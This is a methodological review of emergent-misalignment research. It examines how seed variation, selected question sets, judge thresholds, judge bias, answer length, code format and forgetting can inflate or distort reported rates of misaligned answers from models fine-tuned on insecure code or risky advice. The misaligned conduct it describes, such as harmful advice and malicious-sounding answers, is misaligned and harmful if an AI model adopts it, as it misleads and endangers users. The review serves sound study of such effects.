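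A fine-tuned model's measured rate depends on the average effect of the dataset, the peculiarities of the training run, the choice of questions, and the randomness of individual answers. With one treated run and one control run, the difference between their rates combines the effect of the data with chance variation between runs. No analysis of the answers can separate the two, because every treated answer comes from the same run. Domingues and colleagues give the treated model and its control the same seed, so both start from the same place, but the training data differ and the runs can still diverge for reasons unrelated to the content.

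Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, measured how much results can vary with the random seed. They fine-tuned two small open models on harmless instruction data, repeated each fine-tune with five seeds, and counted how many of 440 unsafe requests each resulting model fulfilled. Fine-tuning made the models substantially more harmful in every case, but the size of the increase depended on the seed. In the most extreme case, two runs that differed only in seed fulfilled 73% and 82% of the requests. Some of that gap comes from randomness in the answers, but a researcher who had run a treatment and a control once each could have mistaken it for an effect of the treatment.

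Schreiber and Goldstein's results are closer to the persona question. They fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code and on secure code, using two seeds, and scored completions from 0 to 10 for alignment. Two of the 12 models became significantly more misaligned after insecure code than after secure code with one seed, and five did with the other. If they had run only one seed, they could have published either number in good faith.

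Their data also contain a small exaggeration effect. In three models, the alignment gap was significant with only one of the two seeds. The gaps in those significant runs were 2.06, 2.29 and 1.00 points, while the averages over both seeds were about 1.5, 1.8 and 0.7. A team that had run only the significant seed would have reported gaps a quarter to a half larger than these averages. Two seeds are too few to determine the true gaps, but the significant run had the larger gap in all three models, as we would expect from Gelman and Carlin's argument.

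Most published studies use very few runs. Fraser and colleagues say that researchers usually run such experiments once because of the cost. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025), a study of cognitive biases in language models, makes the same point and uses three seeds. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) reports the mean of three seeds, and Nadaf uses three in his main comparison. Domingues and colleagues ran each of their 104 combinations once, explaining that more runs would have taken substantially more computing power.

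Three runs are much better than one, but they give a poor estimate of how much runs vary. Chance alone would make all three treated models score worse than all three controls one time in twenty. To draw a stronger conclusion, a researcher has to make an assumption about the variation between runs, and three runs provide little basis for it. The assumption is harmless when every treated run gives 20% and every control gives almost nothing. It matters much more for the finer comparisons common in persona papers, such as which dataset has the strongest effect or whether one mitigation beats another.

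Picking out the highest result from a large sweep with one run per cell can exaggerate an effect, much as the significance filter does. Suppose that 13 datasets, the number Domingues and colleagues used, all had a true misalignment rate of 10%, and that runs varied around it with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The highest of the 13 results would average about 18%. A reader who called that dataset the most dangerous would be mistaking chance variation for a real difference. Averages across a row or column are safer, because each pools many runs.

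Dubiński and colleagues responded well to a suspicious result. They had trained models on mixtures of insecure code and harmless conversations in various proportions, then tested them with an instruction to format answers like code. Misalignment averaged over the eight questions rose with the share of insecure code, but on the question about having one wish it rose and then fell. The peak remained when they trained six models instead of three at the key proportions. More answers from the original three models could not have shown whether the peak was specific to those models.

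*General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026), a paper outside the persona field, comes close to reporting replication the way persona studies need to. It defines its unit of replication as a training run from one seed and treats several saved versions of the same run as repeated measurements. It also lists which results rest on a single run, including those for some of its largest models.

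### 20% on eight questions, 6% on forty-eight

The best-known number in the persona literature also depends on which questions the researchers chose. Betley's fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time on eight selected questions and about 6% of the time on 48 preregistered questions. According to Schreiber and Goldstein, the team selected the eight afterwards for "showcasing interesting behavior". Zhang and colleagues later tested models on much larger sets, including 1,414 everyday questions generated with three chatbots. The original questions in their plain form almost always drew the most misaligned answers.

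This gap differs from the exaggeration in priming, where effects usually shrank or vanished when other laboratories repeated the experiments as closely as they could. If someone asks Betley's model the same eight questions again, the rate should stay near 20%, because some questions draw out more misalignment than others. Zhang and colleagues could predict between 20% and 50% of the variation in scores across questions from the model's internal activations before the narrow fine-tuning. The 20% is a sound measurement for those eight questions, but it is an exaggeration if a reader takes it as the rate for questions in general.

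Some of the gap may still be specific to the model the team was studying when it chose the questions. Betley's team also fine-tuned an open Qwen model on the same code, and in that model the selected and preregistered questions gave about the same rate, 4 to 5%. If the eight selected questions were equally provocative for every model, Qwen should have shown a gap too.

The 6% rate is also specific to the team's 48 questions. Preregistration stopped the team from choosing questions by their results, but it did not make the questions representative of what people ask. The average also doesn't show how widely the effect is spread across questions. It could come from a 6% rate on every question, or from 12 questions at 24% and 36 at zero. The even spread would fit a change in general character much better. Nadaf avoids some of this confusion by stating every rate with its question set, though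 more than half of the answers behind his own 27.7% came from the original eight questions.

One critic, in an online discussion of a follow-up study, argued that the preregistered result undermines the whole finding. The insecure-code model's more exact rate was 5.7%, and a "jailbroken" GPT-4o, which had learned to comply with harmful requests, scored 5.2% on the same questions. On this cleaner test, insecure code had about the same effect as ordinary jailbreaking.

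The comparison is a fair challenge to the idea that insecure code produces a distinctive persona, but two problems weaken it. First, with 48 questions and a correlation of 0.3, each rate is based on the equivalent of at most 160 independent answers, so the difference between them is uncertain by about 5 points in either direction. The two models could differ a good deal without the comparison detecting it. Second, the jailbroken model had also undergone harmful fine-tuning, so its 5.2% rate doesn't show how often an ordinary GPT-4o misbehaves. Models with equal rates can also behave differently, as Domingues and colleagues found when they compared models with identical scores.

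The critic conceded that a rate of around 5% might still be surprising, and this seems right. The training examples were all code, and none mentioned Nazis, marriage or taking over the world. The controls suggest that the expected rate on such questions is close to zero, so about one misaligned answer in 17 is a real change that needs an explanation. When Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment on GPT-4o with their own 240 prompts, none of which had been picked for its results, misalignment rose by 13.4 percentage points. Their scoring differs from Betley's, so this figure can't be compared with the 6%, but selection of the eight questions cannot have produced it.

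The lower rate is harder to reconcile with the stronger language about personas, because a model that gives an acceptable or mediocre answer 94% of the time has not simply become malicious. It might have a malicious character that appears occasionally or only on certain topics, or it might be slightly more likely to say something terrible, with no character behind it. Both descriptions fit an average of 6%, and only the pattern of answers across questions and runs could provide evidence for one over the other.

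## How scoring choices change the measured rate

To measure a misalignment rate, a research team has to choose the questions, choose a judge, decide how low a score must be to count as misaligned, and decide which answers to leave out. Choices like these, in design or analysis, are called researcher degrees of freedom when researchers can defend them and can make them after seeing the data. In 2011, a year before Doyen's replication appeared, psychologists learned how much harm these choices can do.

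### How four common liberties produce false positives

*False-Positive Psychology* (Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn, 2011) used real data and standard statistics, and reported that a Beatles song had made people younger. Twenty students listened to either "When I'm Sixty-Four" or an instrumental piece and then gave their dates of birth. Those who had heard the Beatles were nearly a year and a half younger, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.04).

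The team chose an impossible result on purpose, and later in the article they listed what they had left out. They had tested 34 students and dropped a third song. They had asked eleven other questions, on subjects from politics to the square root of 100, and used one of the answers, the father's age, to adjust the comparison. Without that adjustment the p-value was 0.33, far from significant. They had also checked the results after about every ten students without deciding in advance when to stop.

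Simmons and colleagues simulated 15,000 experiments for each of several combinations of these liberties to see how much they matter. Each experiment began with 20 people per group, and the treatment never had any effect, so every significant result was a false positive.

| What the researcher does | False positives |
|---|---|
| Runs one planned test | 5% |
| Chooses between two related outcomes or their average | 9.5% |
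| Adds 10 people per group if the first test is not significant | 7.7% |
| Adjusts for gender, or looks for an effect that differs by gender | 11.7% |
| Runs three conditions and chooses which to compare | 12.6% |
| Takes the first two liberties | 14.4% |
| Takes the first three | 30.9% |
| Takes all four | 60.7% |

The four liberties compound because a researcher can combine any option for one with any option for the others. A researcher who takes all four gets a false positive about as often as one who runs 18 independent tests and reports the best result.

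The 61% figure applies to a researcher who takes all four liberties while studying an effect that does not exist. It does not estimate how many published findings are false, although many later articles cited the work to suggest a high rate of false positives, according to Replication Index's *Estimating the False Discovery Risk of Psychology Science* (2022). At least one of the liberties was common, since about 70% of behavioural scientists in one survey admitted to looking at interim results before deciding whether to collect more data. Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2018) later recalled that researchers had thought of such practices as minor offences, like jaywalking, until the simulations showed that they were much more serious.

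Gelman and Loken (2013) explain in *The garden of forking paths* why a researcher who runs only one analysis can still have an inflated false-positive rate. Let y be the data and φ the analysis choices, such as which cases to exclude and which groups to compare. If the researcher fixes φ in advance, the test is T(y; φ) and its false-positive rate is the advertised 5%. If the researcher looks at the data and then picks the analysis that seems most sensible, the test is T(y; φ(y)). Different data would then have led to a different test, which might also have been significant. The true false-positive rate includes all those possibilities, so it is above 5% even if the researcher never searched for a significant result.

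Petersen and colleagues reported in 2013 that the link between thicker arms and opposition to redistributing wealth was stronger among men of high socioeconomic status. In their American sample, this result was not significant when they scored the questionnaire on the same scale as in Denmark. It became significant after they removed two questions that correlated poorly with the others and might have sounded odd to Americans. That was a sensible reason to remove them, but the researchers might never have looked for one if the full scale had given a significant result.

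A persona researcher could easily do the same. Suppose a team reads the answers its judge scored exactly 30, finds most of them nasty, and decides to count 30 as misaligned. If those answers had looked mild, the team would have left the threshold unchanged. Either decision is reasonable, and the team would calculate only one rate.

### 240 ways to score one model

Persona studies use different models as judges. Betley's team used GPT-4o, Nadaf used an open Qwen model, and Domingues and colleagues averaged the results from GPT-4.1 mini and an open Llama model. The wording of the judge's instructions can also affect the measured rate.

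The team then needs a threshold, usually 30, and a rule for scores that fall exactly on it. The judge is a language model, which assigns a probability to each number it might write next. The team can therefore use the most likely number as the score, or average all the likely numbers, weighted by their probabilities.

The coherence filter changes the denominator of the misalignment rate. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model on harmless but unpopular aesthetic preferences and collected 1,200 answers, of which 918 passed the filter. They classified 54 of these as misaligned, which is 5.9% of the coherent answers but 4.5% of all answers. Fine-tuning can also affect coherence, so the filter may remove more answers from the treated model than from its control.

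The measured rate also depends on how refusals and code are counted. Under the usual rubric, the judge writes "CODE" when a model answers an ordinary question with unrelated Python. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, exclude such answers and count refusals as fully aligned. Domingues and colleagues keep refusals in the denominator for behaviours such as giving dangerous advice, where refusing is the right response, but remove them for behaviours such as hallucination, where a refusal leaves nothing to check. If 100 coherent answers include 20 refusals and 8 misaligned answers, the misalignment rate is 8% with the refusals and 10% without them.

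The rules for refusals and code hardly mattered in one large set of Africa and Mani's data, where about 1% of the 509,453 answers were refusals and only 151 were code. But those models were trained on financial advice. The rule for code could matter much more for a model trained on code, the classic case in this literature.

Before scoring, a team chooses not only the question set but also a learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights, and a checkpoint, the saved version of the model to test. Domingues and colleagues train for one pass through the data at a learning rate of 0.00001, while Gupta and colleagues train for three passes at 0.0001. Africa and Mani report a rate of 0.00001 for their misaligned models in one appendix and 0.0001 in another.

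Researchers can also discard whole training runs. Africa and Mani excluded runs in which the first fine-tune failed to produce the bad behaviour they wanted to study. They also dropped one type of behaviour because fewer than 20% of 25 runs produced it. They report both decisions, and both make sense for studying what further training does to a model that already behaves badly. But an estimate based only on the runs they kept would overstate how reliably a narrow fine-tune produces bad behaviour.

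Choosing among three judges, two boundary rules, five thresholds, two averaging methods, two question sets and two rules for code answers gives 3 × 2 × 5 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 240 ways to calculate a rate for one trained model. Adding a choice of two learning rates and three checkpoints would bring the total to 1,440.

The 240 analyses share most of their answers, and many give nearly the same rate, so they are not 240 independent chances to find an effect. In the simulation, researchers turned no effect into a significant one. In the best-known persona experiments, however, the controls gave almost no misaligned answers, so scoring choices are more likely to change the size of a real difference than to create a false one.

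### The same answers, scored again

Gupta and colleagues measured how much these choices can change a rate by rescoring three existing sets of answers. They varied the judge, the treatment of scores of exactly 30, and the averaging method. One set came from a model that Kaczér and colleagues had fine-tuned on a legal dataset. The other two came from Gupta and colleagues' own fine-tunes of Llama 3.1 8B, one on the aesthetic preferences and one on ordinary factual answers about subjects such as manure and stool samples.

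| Training data | Judge | Score used | Rate if only scores below 30 count | Rate if 30 also counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | GPT-4o mini | Most likely number | 26.87% | 42.00% |
| Legal | GPT-4o mini | Weighted average | 32.71% | 32.71% |
| Aesthetic preferences | GPT-4o mini | Most likely number | 3.72% | 9.62% |
| Aesthetic preferences | GPT-4o mini | Weighted average | 5.88% | 5.88% |
| Aesthetic preferences | GPT-5 mini | Number written | 8.02% | 12.87% |
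| Manure and stool samples | GPT-4o mini | Most likely number | 3.15% | 6.78% |
| Manure and stool samples | GPT-4o mini | Weighted average | 4.52% | 4.52% |
| Manure and stool samples | GPT-5 mini | Number written | 5.18% | 7.18% |

The measured rate of misaligned answers from the model trained on legal data was 27% or 42%, depending on whether the analysis code used "<" or "≤". For the model trained on aesthetic preferences, the rate ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. Under the stricter boundary rule, changing only the judge more than doubled that model's rate.

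Gupta and colleagues conclude that percentages from different judges are not comparable across studies. The same caution applies to their own observation that their two harmless datasets produced misalignment rates of 5.9% and 4.5%, similar to the 4.0% that Kaczér's team had reported for a model trained on bad code. Other defensible scoring rules would have lowered the 5.9% figure or more than doubled it, so the similarity means little unless the same judge and rules produced all three figures.

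The order of the two harmless datasets was more stable. The aesthetic preferences produced the higher rate under all five combinations of judge and rule, although the gap varied from 0.6 to 5.7 percentage points.

### Why so much depends on a score of exactly 30

Judges scoring on a scale from 0 to 100 use only a few of its points. Nadaf found that his judge's alignment scores took about ten different values. He notes that with a threshold of 30, the misalignment rate mostly measures how often the judge gave one particular score.

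When scores cluster at round numbers, many answers can fall exactly on a round-number threshold. In the legal data, the judge's most likely score was exactly 30 for 15% of the coherent answers, so whether a 30 counts as misaligned changes the classification of all of them. In the aesthetic data, answers at exactly 30 made up 61% of the answers that GPT-4o mini marked as misaligned under the looser rule, which counts a 30 as misaligned.

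A weighted average spreads out the scores that bunch at exactly 30. Suppose the judge has a 40% probability of writing 30, 35% of writing 20 and 25% of writing 40. Its most likely number is 30, but the weighted average is 0.40 × 30 + 0.35 × 20 + 0.25 × 40 = 29, so the answer counts as misaligned. If the probabilities of 20 and 40 were swapped, the average would be 31 and the answer would not count. Hardly any averages equal exactly 30, so the rule for scores of exactly 30 made no difference to the weighted rates.

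Weighting doesn't show that 30 is the right threshold. Many averages will still be close to 30, so a threshold of 25 or 35 could give a noticeably different rate. Weighting also requires the judge's probabilities, which OpenAI did not make available for GPT-5 mini when Gupta and colleagues ran their test. Without those probabilities, a researcher could have the judge score each answer several times and average the results.

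### A result whose direction held

Africa and Mani tested how the choice of threshold affects the measured misalignment rate. They study consistency training, which trains a model to respond similarly to related inputs or across repeated attempts. In this part of their work, they made models misaligned by fine-tuning them on risky financial advice, applied consistency training, and measured whether the misalignment rate fell. To check the effect of the threshold, they recalculated every rate at five thresholds, using the stored scores from 20 misaligned models and 75 consistency training runs.

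| Threshold for misaligned answers | Runs in which the rate fell | Mean fall |
|---|---|---|
| Below 20 | 98.7% | 1.6 points |
| Below 25 | 97.3% | 4.3 points |
| Below 30 | 97.3% | 4.3 points |
| Below 35 | 96.0% | 6.7 points |
| Below 40 | 96.0% | 6.7 points |

At every threshold, the rate fell in at least 96% of the runs, but the mean fall was about four times as large at the loosest threshold as at the strictest.

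The results probably repeat because the judge mostly gives round scores. If it almost never gives a score from 25 to 29, thresholds of 25 and 30 classify the same answers as misaligned, and the same goes for 35 and 40. The five thresholds are then effectively only three different tests. The table also suggests that a boundary rule counting scores of exactly 30 as misaligned would give much the same result as a threshold of 35, a fall of 6.7 points instead of 4.3.

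The direction of the change held because the same scoring rule applied before and after the consistency training. If training raises scores generally, fewer answers score below any given threshold, but the size of the drop depends on how many answers cross that threshold. Africa and Mani infer that consistency training mainly removes borderline answers, with scores between 20 and 40, and has less effect on severe ones. The drops alone don't establish this, because if only 2% of answers scored below 20 before training, a drop of 1.6 percentage points would have removed most of them.

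A result can also be stable across thresholds and still depend heavily on another choice. In Africa and Mani's full set of 160 runs on emergent misalignment, the rate fell in only 72%. If that set includes the 75 runs in the threshold check, the rate fell in only 42 of the other 85, and the selection of runs would have mattered far more than the threshold. The 75 runs also started from only 20 misaligned models, so one starting model with an unusually high measured rate could make several runs look like improvements.

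### Which claims are at risk

Scoring choices are unlikely to explain a large difference between a treated model and its matched control. Gelman and Loken similarly argue that having many possible analyses in psychology would not be a huge problem if real differences were large and measurements were precise. The largest change in the rescoring experiment multiplied a rate by about 3.5. That increase would raise a control's rate from 0.5% to less than 2%, far below the 20% that Betley's team found on its eight selected questions.

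Absolute rates are much more sensitive to scoring choices. Calling a model "20% misaligned" is clear only if the reader also knows the judge, the threshold, the boundary rule, the averaging method and the questions. Scoring choices can also change the size of a measured difference, even within one study. The mean fall in the consistency experiment quadrupled, even though it was already a relative measure, which is how Gupta and colleagues recommend treating misalignment rates.

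Changing the scoring rule can even reverse a small difference between two fine-tuned models. Suppose model A scores below 30 on 6% of its answers and exactly 30 on another 2%, while model B scores below 30 on 4% and exactly 30 on 8%. Model A looks worse under the strict rule, which counts only scores below 30, by 6% to 4%. Model B looks worse under the loose rule, which also counts scores of exactly 30, by 12% to 8%. The finer comparisons in persona papers often involve gaps of this size.

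Nadaf found rates in this range when he fine-tuned a Qwen model on insecure code and on the teaching version of the same code. The judge marked 1.8% to 5.2% of answers as misaligned after insecure code and 4.5% to 8.0% after the teaching version, the reverse of the order Betley's team found. He relied mainly on a measure with no threshold, which compares the model's probability of giving a prepared misaligned answer with its probability of giving an aligned answer of similar length. By that measure, the first training step on insecure code pushed the model further towards misaligned answers than the first step on the teaching version. He had good reasons for preferring this measure and reports both results. But which dataset looks worse depends on the measure and on whether one looks at the first training step or the finished model.

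Fixing the scoring rules in advance would prevent researchers from choosing among such results afterwards. For data that already exist, Simmons and colleagues recommend showing that a finding holds under many equally valid analyses. Domingues and colleagues apply this idea by recalculating their ranking of eight models under 15 combinations of alignment and coherence thresholds. Such checks cost far less than running another psychology experiment. Once persona researchers have stored the judge's scores, they can try every threshold and boundary rule in minutes. If they publish the scores, anyone who doubts the result can do the same.

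## Other causes that can look like a persona

Even when a rate is scored by fixed rules, the explanation for it can be wrong. In priming research, for example, the experimenter may have caused participants to walk slowly.

After their first experiment failed to slow anyone down, Doyen and colleagues recruited 50 new walkers and ten experimenters, each of whom tested five people. In an hour-long briefing, they told half of the experimenters that the old-age words would make people walk more slowly, and told the other half that they would make people walk faster. The first person each experimenter tested was an accomplice who walked as that experimenter had been told to expect. The experimenters also knew which word list each participant had received. Infrared sensors timed every walk, but Doyen's team told the experimenters that the sensors were unreliable and asked them to use a stopwatch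 as well.

| What experimenters expected of primed walkers | Timed by | Old-age words | Neutral words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slower | Sensors | 6.95 s | 6.52 s |
| Slower | Stopwatch | 7.25 s | 6.73 s |
| Faster | Sensors | 6.07 s | 6.01 s |
| Faster | Stopwatch | 5.80 s | 6.43 s |

The sensors recorded that people walked 0.43 seconds slower after seeing the old-age words, but only when the experimenter expected it. Even people who had seen neutral words took half a second longer with experimenters who expected slowness, so the experimenters' beliefs affected how people walked. Their beliefs also affected the stopwatch timings. Experimenters who expected the words to speed people up recorded a gain of 0.63 seconds, which the sensors did not show.

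The treatment here was what the experimenters believed, and five experimenters per belief is a small sample. Bargh also replied, according to Replication Index, that his experimenter had not known the hypothesis or who received which words, and that the person with the stopwatch had not known the condition either. If so, the experimenters' expectations cannot explain his result. However, Doyen's team found that a glance at the word list was enough to reveal the condition.

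### Errors by the judge

In a persona study, software sends the same questions to the treated model and its control, so a researcher's manner cannot influence the answers. The scoring is more open to bias. A widely used judge prompt opens with a description of the model under test and the sentence "I am worried it might be harmful for humans." It ends with a request that the judge not miss any harmful cases. Gupta and colleagues criticise such wording as leading, although their own judge prompt contains it.

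This warning is milder than Doyen's briefing, because the judge reads it for both models and isn't told which one wrote the answer. It probably raises both models' rates. It would distort the difference between them if one model gave more borderline answers, such as rude or eccentric ones, where a little suspicion could change the score. The judge may also be able to tell which model wrote an answer, for instance if only one keeps writing Python.

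Some evidence suggests that extra information can affect a judge's scores. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) compared scores given with no background, with a note that the text was a revision, and with a fuller record that included an earlier score. It concludes that earlier scores compromise a judge's independence. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that scores shifted even when researchers changed the order of the rubric or the labels for the scores. Neither study concerns personas, but a persona researcher could easily run Doyen's experiment on a judge. The judge would score the same stored answers twice, once with a note that they came from a model trained on malicious data and once with a note that they came from the control, so any consistent difference would come from the note.

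A judge can also be badly wrong without any such hint. Yin (2026), in *Trainable Boundary-Keeping Where No Formal Answer Exists*, trained a model to refuse to act on claims that the evidence did not support. A placebo model got the same training, but with the answers shuffled so that they no longer matched the claims. The automatic judge passed 56.2% of the placebo's answers, but raters who did not know which model had written them passed only 5.0%. The placebo had learned to reject almost everything, including 91% of sound claims, so the judge was probably passing refusals that had no good reason behind them.

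Those raters were two sessions of unidentified language models, and they differed from the judge in more ways than not knowing the condition, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of masking alone. The study is more useful as evidence that a judge's errors can depend on the treatment. For another of Yin's models, trained on correctly matched answers, the judge's figure was 98.8% and the masked raters' figures were 95% to 97.5%. The judge failed mainly on one model, which an overall agreement score would have hidden.

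Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had a much better judge in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*. Without any fine-tuning, they put eight harmful answers into a Gemini model's prompt, either as examples to continue or as documents to consult, and then asked it unrelated questions. Human annotators who did not know the condition labelled 320 of the model's answers. Their labels agreed with the judge's at κ = 0.871, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, and with one another's at 0.924.

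The judge caught 85% of the answers that people considered misaligned and wrongly flagged about 1% of the rest. When the model had financial examples to continue, people rated 31.3% of its answers as misaligned and the judge rated 27.5%. In a further audit of 80 answers, a human rater confirmed all 14 that the judge had flagged and found 20 more it had missed. These misses made the effect look smaller than it was. But with a false-alarm rate of 1%, a perfectly behaved model would appear to misbehave about 1% of the time, so we can learn very little from a difference between rates of 1% and 2%.

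Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) report a less reassuring check in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. They compared their judge's scores with human scores on 200 answers and found a correlation of about 0.6, which they take as evidence of reliability. A correlation of that size leaves nearly two thirds of the variation in one set of scores unexplained by the other. Averaging over many answers reduces random error, but not errors that favour one condition.

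Using more judges does not replace human labels either. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) found the parts of a rubric on which five judges disagreed most and had a model rewrite them. The judges then agreed more with one another on a set of news summaries, but their agreement with expert ratings did not detectably change. To detect judge bias in a persona study, researchers should have people label a random sample of answers from both the treated model and its control, without knowing which model wrote each answer. They should then report the judge's misses and false alarms separately for each model.

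### Answer length

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) described a bias in automatic judges toward long answers, even when these are no better than short ones. The length of answers in the training data can also mislead researchers.

In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model could move back and forth between misaligned and aligned behaviour. They fine-tuned the open model Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice, then on safe answers to the same questions, then on the risky advice again. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights fixed. At intervals during training, they collected 50 answers to each of eight harmless questions and scored them with GPT-4o mini.

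The misalignment rate rose sharply during the risky phase and fell after only 40 examples in the safe phase. It then stayed low even when the risky advice returned. A small amount of good data seemed to have removed the bad character and protected the model against acquiring it again.

Rao's team then noticed that the safe answers, which GPT-4o had written, were much longer than the risky ones. They roughly matched the length of each safe answer to its risky counterpart and repeated the training. They report that the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and that risky advice could again misalign a model that had recovered. They saw similar trends with medical advice.

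The length difference undermines conclusions about how easily misalignment can be undone, but it does not explain the original misalignment, which Rao's team reproduced. Wang and colleagues had reported that a small amount of benign data could reverse the misalignment, even when the data had nothing to do with alignment. Before taking that result as evidence of a persona that training can switch on and off, a reader would need to know how long the benign answers were. Rao's experiment doesn't show why length matters. Forty long answers may have more effect than forty short ones simply because they contain more text to learn from. The model may also have learned to give long, careful answers to everything.

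A recovery can also be misleading if the misalignment depends on cues in the prompt. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 harmless conversations. The models could look aligned on the usual questions but still gave misaligned answers when the prompt contained cues from the code training.

Researchers can control for length by matching the answers pair by pair before training and reporting how long the test answers are. Liu and colleagues matched each safe document to a harmful one whose length differed by no more than two words, then told the model to continue in the style of what it had read. The model gave misaligned answers to 54.3% of unrelated questions after the harmful documents and to none after the safe ones. Length therefore cannot account for that effect, though the effect came from the prompt, not from fine-tuning.

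### Format and topic

A model trained on 6,000 pieces of code may learn to answer any question with code. *Replication of Betley et al. (2025)*, an online write-up, describes an extreme case. Its author fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct with a version of LoRA that stores the original weights at low precision, asked each model 85 questions 25 times each, and used GPT-4o to judge the answers.

| Model | Answers scored as misaligned | Answers containing code |
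|---|---|---|
| Trained on insecure code | 18% | 57% |
| Trained on secure code | 12% | 54% |
| Not fine-tuned | 3% | 0.3% |

The model trained on insecure code wrote a web application when asked how to make a quick buck. The judge often scored such answers as misaligned because the code had security holes, which the training had taught the model to write. This model differed from the untrained one by 15 percentage points, but from the model trained on secure code by only 6, and that smaller gap largely disappeared after the author removed the answers containing code. Someone who looked only at the first comparison could have mistaken a habit of writing code for a change of character.

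The usual rubric has a separate label for irrelevant code, so not every study has this problem. Format can also be part of a real effect. When insecure code made up 20% of Dubiński's training mixtures, the models gave almost no misaligned answers without a system prompt. With a system prompt instructing them to fill in a template and write the answer as a Python string, the rate of misaligned answers was 22.3% for GPT-4o and 31.2% for GPT-4.1. The template can't alone explain this, because the rate rose with the share of insecure code, so the format seems to have acted as a cue for what the models had learned.

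Li and colleagues changed the format of the training data while keeping its content. They turned bad medical advice and statements of unpopular taste into small Python functions, and turned insecure code into conversational advice. The conversational versions produced more misalignment than the code versions, and changing the format alone cut the rate by 52.5% on average. This suggests that the effect depends on more than what the data implies about its author's character, since putting the same bad advice inside a function should otherwise have mattered much less.

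One paper argues that the behaviour spreads to prompts that resemble the training data. It measured how far each of 822 real user prompts lay from the training data in the original model's activations. Closer prompts tended to get more harmful answers from the fine-tuned model, with an average correlation of -0.73 between distance and harmfulness across 12 combinations of model and dataset. That figure is inflated because it uses the best-performing layer of each model, although the pattern appeared in many layers. In three of the four datasets, the closer prompts were also more open-ended, so some of the correlation may reflect how much room a prompt leaves for a harmful answer.

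Models that were only instructed to act evil showed no consistent pattern of this kind. Li and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning does not install a general evil persona. Their evidence counts against a persona that is equally active everywhere, but it is compatible with one that appears only in some contexts, as in Dubiński's experiments.

The effect of the training topic can also be mistaken for a persona. A model trained on risky financial advice will probably give risky advice when asked how to make a quick buck, which is one of Betley's eight questions. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) therefore uses a classifier to identify answers within the training subject and does not count them as emergent misalignment. Rao's experiment combined financial training with the same eight questions, so some of the misalignment it measured may have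 been the trained behaviour.

In a stricter test, Liu and colleagues removed every question close to finance, physical risk, medicine, illegality or acute vulnerability, which left 35 of the original 64. Financial examples still produced misaligned answers 28.6% of the time when the model treated them as behaviour to continue, compared with 1.1% when it treated them as documents. The corresponding controls for fine-tuning studies are a model trained on good content in the same format, a test set outside the training subject, and a count of each model's code answers.

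### Damage to the model's abilities

Fine-tuning can erase facts a model had learned. If those include the safe dose of a medicine, the model may recommend a dangerous dose, and the judge would receive harmful advice in fluent English. The coherence filter would not remove it, because the usual instructions allow an incorrect answer to score 100 for coherence.

Gupta and colleagues recommend testing general ability before and after fine-tuning. Some persona studies do this and report little loss, but usually on only a few tests. A lower score can also be hard to interpret. Betley's team found that broadly misaligned models had 47.4% accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, down from the original model's score. The fine-tuned models may have lost the ability to distinguish true answers from false ones, or they may still have it and give false answers anyway.

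Forgetting is a harder way to explain the behavior of the model that Dubiński's team trained on poisonous fish recipes. The model matched the original GPT-4o on TruthfulQA, and general damage should have affected its answers to ordinary questions as well as those about fishing or the sea.

*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* proposes a more specific kind of damage, in which the model partly loses its ability to represent different characters and keep them apart. In four families of models, harmful fine-tuning made answers more all-or-nothing when the model was playing an assigned character, and made repeated answers to the same question less stable. Tests of general capability and simple instruction-following gave evidence against an overall loss of ability. The proposed damage is very different from acquiring a stable, malicious character, and a test of general knowledge would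 not detect it.

Researchers can test for forgetting more directly by asking the fine-tuned model plain multiple-choice questions about the relevant facts. If it picks the safe dose there but recommends a dangerous one in conversation, forgetting doesn't explain the bad advice. To look for the narrower damage, they can ask the model to play several characters and check whether each stays distinct and consistent.

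### Disturbance from any unusual data

Perhaps almost any odd dataset disturbs a model enough to produce some bad answers. Gupta and colleagues chose their two harmless datasets to test this. Fine-tuning on the 5,000 exchanges about unpopular aesthetic tastes led to a misalignment rate of 5.88% (54 of 918), and fine-tuning on the 200 practical answers with scatological themes led to 4.52% (47 of 1,039). Both rates are close to Kaczér's 4.01% for malicious code.

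Even allowing for differences in scoring, these figures mean that a misalignment rate of around 5% in a small Llama model is not by itself evidence that malicious training data caused it. A study has to show that harmful data produces more misalignment than equally unusual harmless data. The comparison has to use the same base model, because model families differ a good deal in how readily they become misaligned. Gupta's baseline therefore can't be subtracted from a rate measured in GPT-4o.

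It is less clear what the baseline consists of. Gupta and colleagues say that their results do not distinguish between eroded safety training, lost capability, a persona and other explanations. The aesthetic dataset is an especially doubtful example of neutral data because Woodruff (2025) built it to test whether a preference for unpopular art and music could cause misalignment. He had noticed that models already misaligned by other datasets tended to have that preference. *Aesthetic Preferences Can Cause Emergent Misalignment* reports that GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 15.9% of the time after training on the dataset.

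Woodruff's controls make simple disturbance a weaker explanation. Training on popular tastes, expressed in the same contexts and just as strongly, caused notably less misalignment. Unpopular tastes still had an effect when the answers were longer and the preferences milder. Someone who says they love out-of-tune recorder solos may be trying to provoke, and a model could have learned to write like a person who enjoys provoking people. If so, the 5.88% is itself a persona effect, and subtracting it as a baseline would remove part of the effect the researcher is trying to measure.

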